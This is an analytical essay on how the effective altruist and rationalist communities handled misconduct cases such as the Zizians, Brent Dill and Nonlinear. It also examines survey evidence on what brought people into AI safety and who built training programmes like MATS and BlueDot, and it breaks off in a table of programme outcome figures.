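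The warning about Leverage also came late. The original organization broke up in 2019, but Zoe Curzi, a former member, didn't publish a detailed account of what it had done to her until October 2021.

### What the courts have and have not decided about the Zizians

Two of the six people whose deaths are linked to the Zizians were members of the group. Landlord Curtis Lind shot one, and a Border Patrol agent shot the other. The table combines information from WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to Border Patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), and Courthouse News.

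| Who died | What prosecutors allege | Accused | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a Zizian, in 2022 | Tenants facing eviction in Vallejo, California, attacked Lind, who shot Borhanian | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Trial postponed several times |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, on 31 December 2022 | Their daughter arranged their deaths at their home in Pennsylvania | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026 |
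| Curtis Lind, in January 2025 | Snyder killed him | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Border Patrol agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a Zizian, in January 2025 | Youngblut opened fire on Maland at a traffic stop in Vermont, and another agent shot Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut, charged with Maland's murder | No trial date in June 2026 |

No court appears to have convicted anyone of these killings as of November 2026. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty and, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial*, has schizoaffective disorder. The court suspended that case to decide whether Dao was mentally fit for trial. Lind was due to be a star witness against Dao and Leatham when he was stabbed to death.

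Tanner Rouse, the prosecutor in Pennsylvania, says he is certain that Michelle Zajko was in her parents' house and arranged their deaths, but he doesn't claim to know who fired. He told reporters, "We don't have a smoking gun." His evidence includes a neighbor's camera recording of a car arriving at about 11:29 pm and, two minutes later, a high voice shouting what sounded like "Mom". Police also found Zajko's driver's license in the house. Zajko denied the killings in a letter to the media in 2025, and in a later court filing she suggested that her father had killed her mother and then himself. Police found two shell casings near the bodies but no gun, so a murder-suicide is unlikely unless somebody removed the gun. In a separate federal case, prosecutors say that Zajko lied to a gun dealer in Vermont and gave Youngblut a gun used in the shooting of Maland.

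LaSota is the group's alleged leader, but Courthouse News noted after her arrest that prosecutors had not charged her with any of the killings, and later reports don't mention such a charge. Maryland police arrested her with Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks on a mountainside. All three face state gun, drug and trespassing charges. Fortune (2026) reported that Blank left jail on bail a year later. His lawyer has said that the company he was in is not a reason to hold him.

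LaSota also faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive. In March 2026 her lawyer told the judge there was reason to think she couldn't understand the proceedings, according to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026). She said she wanted to represent herself, and Fenton (2026) reported in November that she will, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. A judge would not normally allow this if the court still considered her unfit for trial.

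The power to exclude people from events would have made little difference here, because a ban has little effect on somebody who has already stopped coming. Only the police could have protected Lind. LaSota had already broken with the rationalist mainstream by 2019, when police arrested her and several others at a protest outside a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Authorities say she later faked her death to escape the charges. People who joined her also tended to cut off their old friends. Several of Brennan's interviewees said the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was that they disappeared from the internet for a few months.

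### Exclusion without a central body

Abusers who still want to attend meetups are a more common problem. Jeff Kaufman, who takes part in EA and helps keep a folk-dance group safe, explained in *Decentralized Exclusion* (2023) why they are hard to deal with. Anyone can host a contra dance, a rationalist meetup or an EA dinner. Kaufman's local group can ban a dancer after several people complain, but hundreds of other dances can still admit them.

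Kaufman looked for cases in which a whole community had managed to remove someone, and thought they had two things in common. The misconduct was clear enough that nearly everyone who looked into it would agree, and somebody had made detailed accusations in public. A burst of what he calls "drama" then spreads the news. If the person turns up somewhere new years later, a host who has doubts can read the accusations and reach the same conclusion.

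Kaufman gives examples from EA, contra dance and the rationalist community. EA excluded Gleb Tsipursky in 2016 for what Kaufman calls a range of shady behavior, which continued after apologies. CEA didn't have a formal Community Health team until two years later, so EA has used public evidence too. Contra dancers excluded a man in 2017 over allegations of grooming and rape, and rationalists excluded Brent Dill in 2018.

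Both conditions matter because each host decides alone. Suppose a banned person approaches 20 hosts, and each has a 90% chance of knowing about the ban and enforcing it. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A clear public record raises the 90% and helps hosts correct their mistakes.

A vague accusation does much less to get someone excluded. Kaufman mentions an effective altruist who apologized in public without making clear what he had done. People aren't sure what to think, so they have mostly, but not completely, excluded him. Duncan Sabien's warning about unnamed staff at CFAR's workshops had the same weakness.

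Kaufman admits that his approach demands a lot from victims, who may fear retaliation, publicity or being sued for defamation. He thinks people should still try to make progress privately in such cases, but decentralization keeps limiting what they can do.

### How rationalists excluded Brent Dill

CFAR had a small council of volunteers that handled disputes among people who had attended its workshops. In early 2018, the council considered complaints about Dill and decided that he could keep coming to CFAR events. Its members had no special training and belonged to the same social circle as the people they were judging.

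In September 2018, women who had been involved with Dill published long accounts online, accusing him of sexual and psychological abuse. Readers could now see details that CFAR's council had missed or misjudged, and opinion quickly turned against him. CFAR banned him and later published an account of its own mistakes. LessWrong's moderators did not ban his account until December 2019.

Excluding Dill worked, but only after a private process had failed and his accusers had described intimate experiences to thousands of strangers. His case also met Kaufman's conditions unusually well, because several people told consistent stories that anyone could link to.

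The case of Michael Vassar, a former president of the organization that became MIRI, was much messier. One woman accused him of sexual assault in a Twitter thread that also accused other people and mixed serious accusations with milder ones, such as being a bad partner. Others said he had induced psychosis in people, which outsiders found hard to evaluate, and some of them changed their minds. Kaufman doesn't blame the accusers for this, but nobody had a single clear page to show a skeptical host. A rationalist community center in Berkeley and Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's old blog, both banned Vassar, but he was still invited to speak at an online meetup for the blog's readers. Kaufman did not expect the exclusion to hold until Bloomberg published further allegations in March 2023.

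### What CEA's Community Health team can do

People can report misconduct in EA confidentially to CEA's Community Health team instead of going public. Its staff talk to the people involved and decide whether to act. They can warn someone, advise a local group or bar a person from CEA's events without having to convince the whole movement.

A ban from CEA events matters to anyone who wants a career in EA, because employers and funders attend, but it matters much less to someone who preys on people at house parties. The team can't close a group house, fire someone from an independent charity or stop a rationalist host from inviting a banned person to dinner. In those places it depends on other people's cooperation, much as Kaufman's accusers do, but it can't always tell those people what it knows without breaking a promise to the person who complained.

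Confidentiality can also be unfair to the accused. If the team withholds details that would identify the complainant, the accused may have to answer a charge without knowing exactly what it is. Other people see that somebody has stopped attending but have to guess why, and they can't check whether the team treated a famous researcher as strictly as it would a student.

Critics have also worried about whose interests the team serves. In 2018 Alexey Guzey sent Julia Wise, CEA's main contact for such matters, a draft criticizing a book by William MacAskill, who had co-founded CEA. Guzey sent it on the understanding that she would keep it private. She shared it with MacAskill, apparently by mistake, and later apologized. Even so, anyone thinking of reporting one of CEA's leaders would have reason to worry that the report might not stay private.

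### The misconduct reports of 2023

In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women had described misconduct in EA ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Much of the article concerned the Bay Area, where effective altruists and rationalists live and work together, and where someone's landlord or date may also influence their next job. A Bloomberg article the following month, mainly about rationalists, included similar complaints from women.

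One woman told TIME that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview and stay at his home, then made a sexual remark to her when she arrived. Later that month, Owen Cotton-Barratt said he was the man. He was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, and he resigned from its board.

Wise had known about the incident since 2021. She had spoken to Cotton-Barratt about it, but she did not tell the other trustees until TIME published its article. She acknowledged that she had handled parts of the case badly. Cotton-Barratt sat on the board that oversaw her employer, so she was dealing with a complaint about someone well above her. This would be difficult for anybody, but a reporting system most needs to handle complaints about people in senior positions.

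Wise is also married to Kaufman, who published his essay three weeks after Cotton-Barratt's announcement. He disclosed that his wife was on the Community Health team and said he had not shown it to her. His argument is unfavorable to both systems, but the overlap shows how few people in EA can discuss these matters without personal ties to those involved.

Rationalists had no team to blame for mishandling the cases in Bloomberg's article. This spared them a scandal about an official cover-up, but it also left the women with fewer places to go. A journalist collected their accounts, checked them and published an article that a host could link to. Both articles reached far more people than any forum post could have. But neither community controlled when the articles appeared or which cases they included, and an outside reporter has little reason to follow up on a case that won't interest the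 public.

Staff whose job is to receive reports can still fail to understand them. For example, in 2024 CEA's HR department overlooked a disclosure that an employee had been sexually assaulted.

### The Nonlinear affair

A third way to act on a warning is for someone with no official role to investigate it. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, published a long post about Nonlinear, a small EA organization that supported AI safety projects. Two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had lived and traveled with Nonlinear's founders. They described low pay, heavy dependence on their employers and pressure to do things they were uncomfortable with. They feared retaliation if they spoke publicly.

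Pace spent several hundred hours on the investigation and paid each of the two women $5,000. He told readers that he had deliberately looked for negative information and was not trying to give a balanced picture. Nonlinear's founders had a long call with him shortly before publication and asked for another week to send evidence. One of them threatened to sue for libel if he didn't wait. Pace published anyway, partly because he thought a delay would give the founders time to pressure his sources.

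Nonlinear replied in December with a very long rebuttal with screenshots of messages. Its founders disputed many of the claims, including the claim that they had left Alice without vegan food when she was ill. Some readers who had condemned Nonlinear in September now thought Pace had misled them. Others thought the founders had disproved details but not the general picture of an unhealthy workplace, or that the rebuttal's tone confirmed that picture.

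The writer TracingWoodgrains then compared Pace's methods with those of professional journalists. He argued that Pace should have waited for the evidence, because a week's delay would have done little harm compared with the damage a false claim could do to Nonlinear. His argument is persuasive for claims that documents could settle. Pace's worry about his sources was also reasonable, but he could have addressed it by checking the most serious allegations with Nonlinear earlier, or by leaving out the ones he couldn't check.

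Lightcone also runs LessWrong, where Pace published his post and where Lightcone's staff moderate the discussion. Pace had no obvious financial reason to harm Nonlinear, and he disclosed his payments to the two women. But someone accused by a Lightcone employee has to defend themselves on Lightcone's website, whereas a newspaper that investigates a local business does not usually own the place where the owner has to reply.

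The affair shows the limits of Kaufman's conditions. Pace's accusations were public and extremely detailed, yet people who read both sides carefully still disagreed, so there was no consensus for hosts and funders to enforce. Detailed accusations help a community exclude someone only when the facts are clear, and in a workplace dispute the detail can give each side more to argue about.

### Speed, fairness, reach and conflicts of interest

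The Community Health team should be able to act faster than a decentralized community, since its staff can bar someone as soon as they are satisfied that a complaint is true. A decentralized community has to wait until a victim is ready to speak in public, which took about two years after Leverage broke up. But the team is only faster if its staff are willing to act. In Cotton-Barratt's case, the right person received the complaint in 2021, but the board did not hear of it until 2023. CFAR, by contrast, banned Dill the same year its council first considered complaints about him.

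Fairness to the accused is harder to compare. In a public case the accused can see the evidence and answer it, as Nonlinear's founders did, but by then much of the damage has happened. A mistaken ban from EA Global does less harm to someone's reputation, and CEA can quietly reverse it. But the person may be unable to show that it was a mistake, because they don't know what was in the complaint. An appeal to somebody outside CEA, who could read the whole file without publishing it, would partly fix this at modest cost.

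A public record is better at warning people in places that no organization controls. A host in Perth who has never heard of the Community Health team can still find the accusations against Dill in a minute. A CEA ban reliably covers CEA's own conferences, but few people elsewhere would know about it. The team is better at handling less serious misconduct, such as a man who makes a newcomer uncomfortable at every event. Few people would write a public post about him or want him named online, but the team can tell him to stop.

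Conflicts of interest affect both arrangements, because the people who know enough to judge a case usually know the accused. CFAR's council judged members of its own circle, and Wise handled a complaint about one of the people who oversaw her employer. A central team can reduce the problem with rules, which informal groups rarely have, about who steps aside and who hears complaints against trustees. But relying on one central team means that a victim who distrusts CEA has no second team to approach. The woman who complained about Cotton-Barratt got the board's attention by talking to a magazine.

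## What surveys say brought people into AI safety

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it expected to do a great deal of good, to learn which recruiting efforts had changed their careers and decide what to fund. The 217 respondents filled in a long questionnaire about their lives. Most were doing or considering longtermist work, which includes AI safety but also work on other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

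The results describe an earlier period, as the survey took place two years before ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy had asked its advisers for people who had come to their attention since 2017, and Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021) that most of the influences respondents reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The median respondent first came across EA or related ideas in 2015, at age 20.

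### How Open Philanthropy measured influence

Respondents had to think of anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, then pick the four most important things. Their 867 answers included conversations, medical school and "my mom". Slightly under half of the answers had a clear connection to EA or related ideas.

Open Philanthropy waited until then to show them a list of 34 organizations, written works and places for discussion, and to ask how each had affected them. An influence got 10 points from someone it had "helped a lot", 3 if it had "helped" and 1 if it had "slightly helped". Hindrances got the equivalent negative points. If somebody chose two answers for the same influence, Rose averaged the two scores.

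Suppose one respondent said that 80,000 Hours helped a lot, a university group helped, and LessWrong both helped and slightly hindered. That answer would give 80,000 Hours 10 points, the group 3, and LessWrong (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If nobody else answered, 80,000 Hours would have 10 of the 14 points, or 71%.

Rose also counted how often people mentioned each influence in their own words and how often they put it among their top three from the list. He recommended giving all these measures about equal weight, because each had flaws. He calculated most of them twice, the second time giving more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy thought more valuable.

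The rankings differed considerably depending on whether respondents saw a list. EA groups ranked first or tied for first without a list, but fourth or seventh with one. Open Philanthropy ranked thirteenth or fifteenth without a list, but first or second with one. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey, and some may have credited it for projects it had funded. Rose suspected that people sometimes answered the easier question of whether they liked an organization, rather than whether it had helped them.

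### What the 2020 respondents credited

Of the credit that respondents gave to the 34 influences, 60 to 70% went to organizations, 20 to 30% to written works, and 10 to 20% to groups and discussion platforms. Rose could include conversations with particular people on only one measure. On that measure, those conversations got about 30% of the credit and organizations' share fell to about 40%.

The organizations in the first figure include MIRI, CFAR and OpenAI, so it does not measure the influence of professional EA alone. The written works include Peter Singer's as well as Yudkowsky's. Rose classified 10 of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it, but he published only the top ten scores on each measure, to avoid unfairly damaging the organizations at the bottom. As a result, nobody outside Open Philanthropy can add up the totals for the two communities.

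The influences that scored well most consistently were 80,000 Hours, CEA, EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Yudkowsky, Singer and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most of CEA's points came from its conferences. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI scored as well on some measures but much worse on others. Respondents were told to count Yudkowsky's writing separately from LessWrong, so the site's score does not include the Sequences.

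Yudkowsky's essays and fan fiction had thus done about as much for these people as whole organizations had. This is the best evidence in the survey for the rationalists' way of doing things, and it may understate the case because Rose did not adjust the scores for cost. Yudkowsky finished most of the Sequences in 2009, and people still read them without anyone paying each year for advisers or conference halls. However, funders can't hire another Yudkowsky the way they can hire another adviser.

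Respondents also disliked rationalist sources more often, and more often said that these sources had done harm, though not in every case. Reports of harm were rare overall, and some of the disliked sources still had a high net score.

The best-scoring influence in the survey had about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none had more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts had done over a hundred times as much as the rest. The results are a reason to doubt that one organization or author built the field.

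### How much credit did university groups get?

Open Philanthropy also examined the 66 local groups respondents mentioned. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, found that university groups received 65–75% of the points that went to groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received around half, partly because they were older than most.

Groups and discussion platforms together got at most 20% of the credit for bringing people into AI safety. Even if EA groups had earned all of that, university groups could have received at most 0.75 × 20% = 15% of the total.

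University groups' real share must have been lower, because the same category includes online forums and rationalist meetups, which Rose left out when he compared groups. For example, if the category received 15% of the credit and EA groups earned two thirds of that, EA groups would have 10% of the total. If university groups had 70% of that 10%, their share would be 7%.

This limit applies only to the credit respondents gave groups, and groups may have mattered more than that. A student who hears about 80,000 Hours at a group's first meeting may later credit 80,000 Hours rather than the group. The open-ended question, on which groups did so well, may be a better guide to how people remember their own lives.

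A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. Several said that being in charge had drawn them further into EA, which is a kind of help that groups can't offer to every member.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran the survey again in 2023 with 329 people, including employees of AI companies and staff of organizations that work on AI safety and policy. Outsiders heard little about the results for some time. In *Rekindling the Fire*, a presentation meant to persuade people to run EA groups, McCurdy cited an unreleased survey by the funder, presumably this one, in which respondents mentioned university groups more often than any other community-building effort.

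Asya Bergal, who makes grants for recruiting and training at what is now Coefficient Giving, published some of the figures three years later in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She reports how many people, without seeing a list, named each influence among their top four.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
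| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR, a summer camp on rationality | 7 | 2% |
| CEA, named as such | 6 | 2% |

These percentages can't be added together, because the same person could name four influences. Between 11% and 21% of people named at least one of the four rationalist sources in the table. The lower figure assumes that everyone who named the others also named Yudkowsky, and the higher one (68 people) assumes that nobody named more than one. For university groups, 80,000 Hours and EA's conferences, the range is 25% to 57%, so more people named at least one of these than named a rationalist source, however much the answers overlapped.

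That is a real advantage for organized recruiting, but the sample was skewed toward it. Bergal's team found some respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and people who knew that a funder was asking may have thought first of projects it funded. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data. The table also leaves out less common answers.

Not all the university groups are EA groups, either. Some of the people whose careers Bergal describes started in AI safety clubs, such as the one at Harvard. Students ran these groups, and Open Philanthropy paid many of the organizers directly at the time, so it is hard to say how much credit CEA deserves for the 25%.

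The 2% for CEA is far too low as a measure of its influence, since CEA runs EA Global and supports the organizers of EAGx. Between 38 and 44 people, or about 12 to 13%, mentioned CEA or the conferences, which is close to the figure for Yudkowsky's writing.

CFAR, which had done well on some measures in 2020, does not appear in Bergal's table. Most of the influences in the 2023 survey date from 2020 to 2022, and CFAR had largely stopped running workshops by then. Yudkowsky's writing still did well, although he had published most of it more than ten years earlier.

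### How people find effective altruism

The EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs, has a much larger and less select group of respondents, but it records how people first heard of effective altruism, and many of them never get involved in AI safety.

In 2014, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong. By 2024, LessWrong's share had fallen to single digits, while that of 80,000 Hours had risen from 3–5% to 15.8%, second only to personal contacts at 17.9%. Almost a quarter of the newest members had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours.

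The drop in LessWrong's share makes its decline look larger than it is, because a share can fall while the number of people stays the same. If LessWrong had introduced 400 of a movement's first 1,000 members, its share would be 40%. If the movement then grew to 5,000 entirely by other routes and nobody left, that share would fall to 8%.

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, another rationalist source, had introduced 8.4% of the 2024 respondents to EA, up from 4.4% in 2022. But about 15% of respondents found the survey through the blog and about 19% through 80,000 Hours, so Rethink Priorities checked how the results changed without those respondents.

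| | All respondents | Without people referred by that source |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA through 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| First heard of EA through Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten was important for getting involved | 25.4% | 16.8% |

The blog's share of first contacts falls by nearly half. The figures imply that roughly 31% of the people who reached the survey through the blog had first heard of EA there, compared with 4.6% of everyone else. For 80,000 Hours, the corresponding figures are about 35% and 11.5%.

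The lower figures are probably too low. People who discovered EA through Alexander's blog are likely to still read it, so removing his readers removes many people he did introduce. The true share is probably between the lower and higher figures. It is also unclear how much of the blog's rise since 2022 was real, because the number of readers who took the survey may have changed.

Astral Codex Ten was a more common first contact among people who were only slightly involved in EA (11.9%) than among the highly involved (5.4%). Local and university groups were more common among the highly involved (10.1%) than the slightly involved (6.4%). Within EA, it seems that blogs attract casual readers while groups produce committed members. But the figures don't show which source produces more AI safety researchers, because a rationalist who works full-time on AI safety and has never been to an EA event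 would count as only slightly involved.

People often come to AI safety through EA. Earlier rounds of the survey suggested that about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritized a different cause. Someone who joined EA because of malaria nets may be working on AI five years later, so how they found EA is part of how they found AI safety. The published figures on how people first encountered EA don't separate these people from those who still work on malaria.

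### What is known about the researchers themselves

A survey of how AI safety researchers entered the field would be much more useful than any of this. AE Studio, a company with its own research agenda in AI alignment, came close in 2024 with *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. It covers their opinions, personalities and moral values, but not what brought them into their work.

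Even if it had, AE Studio would have had trouble interpreting the answers, because it found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. A researcher who entered the field from a university laboratory and read neither site would probably never have heard of the survey. This problem would be worse in a poll of LessWrong readers, since all of them would have already found LessWrong.

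One person who had given up on AE Studio's questionnaire because of its length suspected that busy senior people had done the same. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers in the survey were funded and about 75% had worked on alignment for more than a year. These figures address the concern that the respondents were mostly amateurs, but they don't show that the respondents were typical of the field.

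The survey is still useful for judging the others. The effective altruists in it considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, though they expected other effective altruists to favor AI risk. Recruiting people to EA is therefore an indirect way of recruiting them to AI safety, at least among people who read the Forum and answer surveys.

Only about 40% of the researchers had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Most of the rest would have entered after the years that Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey mainly covers, and may have come by other routes. Bergal thinks that people reach AI safety through effective altruism far less often than they used to, and that many newcomers now learn about the subject directly.

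Applications to MATS, which matches aspiring researchers with mentors, fit this account. In one round its largest sources of applicants were, in order, personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course in AI safety, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and student groups devoted to AI safety. LessWrong brought in slightly more applicants than 80,000 Hours, whereas 80,000 Hours was far ahead in the 2023 survey. The two lists measure different things, though, since an applicant may have known about AI safety for years before seeing a post about MATS. About a fifth of the people in several recent rounds were undergraduates, and about half were already working.

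The newest influences are too recent to appear in any of these surveys. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* mentions its podcast, the video series *AI in Context* and the forecast *AI 2027* as common first introductions to the subject. 80,000 Hours produces the first two, and Lightcone built the website for the third, so both professional EA and a rationalist organization are still reaching newcomers. Nobody has yet published how many of those viewers and readers became researchers.

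### Several influences on one person

Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal how he came to the field. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. A few years later he went to ESPR, the rationality camp. At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group, but he still expected to go into finance.

In Nanda's second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers and should just find out more. The adviser also introduced him to people who worked on the problem, some of whom he already knew but hadn't dared to contact. Nanda later nearly took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm. He decided to spend a year on AI safety internships instead, and Anthropic then hired him.

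A rationalist could say that Yudkowsky's novel recruited Nanda, and an effective altruist could say that 80,000 Hours did. Both may be right. If he would have gone into finance had either the novel or the conversation been missing, then each has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, and adding the two effects together counts him twice.

The opposite can happen too. A student might read LessWrong and belong to a university group, either of which would have been enough to persuade them. Removing only one would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, but if both were removed, the student would be doing something else. Open Philanthropy's percentages have to add up to 100, so they can't correctly represent this case or the opposite one.

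The people who coded the answers needed rules for dividing credit. Some respondents in 2020 credited workshops that MIRI and CFAR had run jointly, and Rose gave each organization half the credit, as CFAR's Anna Salamon had recommended. When a respondent credited a coaching session at 80,000 Hours, Rose usually split the credit equally between the organization and the coach. These rules are reasonable, but another analyst could have chosen different ones and got a different ranking.

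Chance makes credit even harder to assign. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks he probably owes his job to a hot tub conversation with its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, at a retreat run by student AI safety groups. The student organizers deserve some of the credit, and so does Shlegeris for going. Bergal chose these stories herself, so they are better evidence of how people enter the field than of how often each route works.

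### The people who are missing

Like the surveys about FTX, these surveys mostly reach people who stayed. Rose warned that the 2020 results mainly covered success stories and would provide little information about anyone an organization had driven away.

Surveys of people in AI safety leave out those whom a source kept out of the field, and counting them could change the ranking. Suppose that 100 people come across each of two sources. The first leads 20 of them into AI safety and puts nobody off. The second leads 25 into the field but puts off 10 others who would otherwise have entered by another route, so its net contribution is 15. A survey of people in the field would still rank the second source higher, by 25 to 20.

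Rationalist sources are the obvious candidates for such a correction, because even the people who stayed complained about them more often, but the correction needed may be smaller than the complaints suggest. Someone who dislikes a blog can join a university group instead, whereas a student who dislikes the only group on campus may have nowhere else to go. Finding out would require tracking down people who looked at AI safety and chose another career.

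Selective programmes could fairly easily compare their participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an essay on the EA Forum, found that none of 17 programmes had done so. Those that discussed what would have happened without them had only asked their own participants.

People also disagree about what counts as success. OpenAI did well in the 2020 survey once Rose gave more weight to people whose careers seemed valuable, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had helped them do good. A commenter on Bergal's post suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all grown, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to work on existential risk. The commenter argued that if those companies have increased the danger, such efforts have probably done more harm than good.

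Habryka found that plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames recruiters for the companies must also credit them with a community that has a long public record of worrying about AI and that people now turn to for advice. Bergal agreed with much of this and thought the world would be worse off without the movement. Surveys of individual careers can't settle the question, because respondents can report how they got their jobs but don't know whether the world is safer as a result.

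### 80,000 Hours is not CEA

80,000 Hours has the strongest survey figures of any professional EA organization. It has paid staff, a strategy and a large budget, so its success is good evidence that paid professionals can bring people into a field. That success is much weaker evidence for a central steward, because 80,000 Hours chooses its own priorities, as it did when it turned towards AI and CEA did not.

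80,000 Hours and CEA help each other, though neither needs to be in charge of the other to do so. For example, an adviser at 80,000 Hours can suggest that someone attend a CEA conference. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 59% said that CEA had also influenced their career plans. Most respondents (61%) named 80,000 Hours as their biggest influence, and 7% named CEA. People who had used 80,000 Hours were likely to rate it highly, and CEA would no doubt have done better in a survey handed out at EA Global.

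## Who built the programmes that train AI safety researchers

A student who decides to work on AI safety after reading LessWrong or talking to an adviser at 80,000 Hours still has to learn to do research and find funding. People from both communities built training programmes because few universities taught the subject when the first programmes began. The largest is MATS, whose mentored fellowships last about three months.

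### How MATS began at Stanford

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme on threats to humanity's survival, ran the first version of MATS. In December 2021, SERI announced that it was six weeks into a trial and that Evan Hubinger, who had spent years at MIRI, had done all the mentoring. To finish, each participant wrote a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum.

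Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS with Christian Smith, was one of about five people in the trial. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, he credits Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding it. They took participants only through nominations from an early AI safety course that later became BlueDot Impact, and held no open applications. Kidd joined the staff as soon as the trial ended. Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, Warlop left soon afterwards, and Kidd and Smith expanded the programme.

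Both the EA and rationalist communities supplied people. Kidd had organized an EA group at the University of Queensland for four years, and the participants came from a course that EA organizers in Cambridge ran. Their mentor was from MIRI, and most of their reading came from a forum that Lightcone runs.

### Open Philanthropy's grants and the move to Berkeley

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote in March 2026 that the organization first gave $250,000 to the students' side project in 2019. The date is puzzling because the trial began in late 2021, and the funder's page on its first MATS grants mentions only one earlier grant, from May 2021. Berger may have misremembered or been counting a forerunner.

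The later grants are easier to trace. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, recommended $195,000 for the first cohort, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists just over $1 million for the second. For the third, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.0 million through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and added $1.5 million through a charity called AI Safety Support. It also recommended $457,380 for the AI company Conjecture to host an extension in London. The fourth cohort got $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy through AI Safety Support and about $430,000 through BERI. These grants total about $6.9 million for the four cohorts.

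The amount Open Philanthropy recommended for the fourth MATS cohort was large for a former side project but not for Open Philanthropy, which recommended eight times as much, $13.4 million, in general support for CEA in June 2023.

The grants paid for scholars to work near Berkeley's alignment researchers. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and used all of Lighthaven for offices and housing, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. So a programme that had started with EA money and recruits was based on a rationalist campus, and Lightcone had a large customer for its expensive new building.

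MATS eventually outgrew its fiscal sponsor, and Kidd and Smith set up a separate charity. MATS now has other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, but still describes itself as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". Berger disclosed that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. MATS is legally independent, but it would probably have to shrink if Coefficient Giving withdrew its funding.

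### BlueDot, ARENA, AI Safety Camp and student groups

BlueDot Impact grew out of a reading course on AI safety that EA Cambridge ran in 2021, with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. Three organizers, Dewi Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter, turned the work into a separate organization in 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended $388,890 in general support in 2023, and BlueDot has raised $35 million in all. It teaches mainly online, so it can take far more people than a residential fellowship can.

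Callum McDougall started ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches the engineering skills needed for AI safety research. He built on material from an earlier bootcamp at Redwood Research, whose chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, had worked at MIRI. ARENA meets at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that Kidd helped to found, and has received grants from Open Philanthropy. ARENA described its early 2026 course as arguably the most successful of its "2025 grant period", which suggests that it depends on grants from one period to the next.

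AI Safety Camp is older than any of these. Linda Linsefors, Remmelt Ellen and other volunteers held the first camp in Gran Canaria in 2018, and later camps moved online. Ellen had co-founded EA Netherlands. The camp spends between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and has had trouble raising more. No large funder has wanted to pay for it, which is the main reason it depends less on any large funder than MATS does.

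Student AI safety groups have no single founder. Many started as offshoots of EA groups, and Open Philanthropy used to pay many of their organizers. Kairos, which now provides most of their support, began inside CEA and then became independent. It raised $50 million in 2026. CEA deserves more direct credit for Kairos than for any of the other programmes. It also let a successful service leave, which central bodies often find hard to do.

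### What the outcome figures can show

MATS has become much harder to get into. It admitted a third of applicants in summer 2022, 15% in the winter of 2023–24 and about 4% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%) for summer 2026. The table gives the most recent figures for MATS and three other programmes.

| Programme | Figure | Who produced it | Comparison group |
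|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security | MATS | None |
| MATS | Each additional fellow costs $40,800 | MATS | Not applicable |
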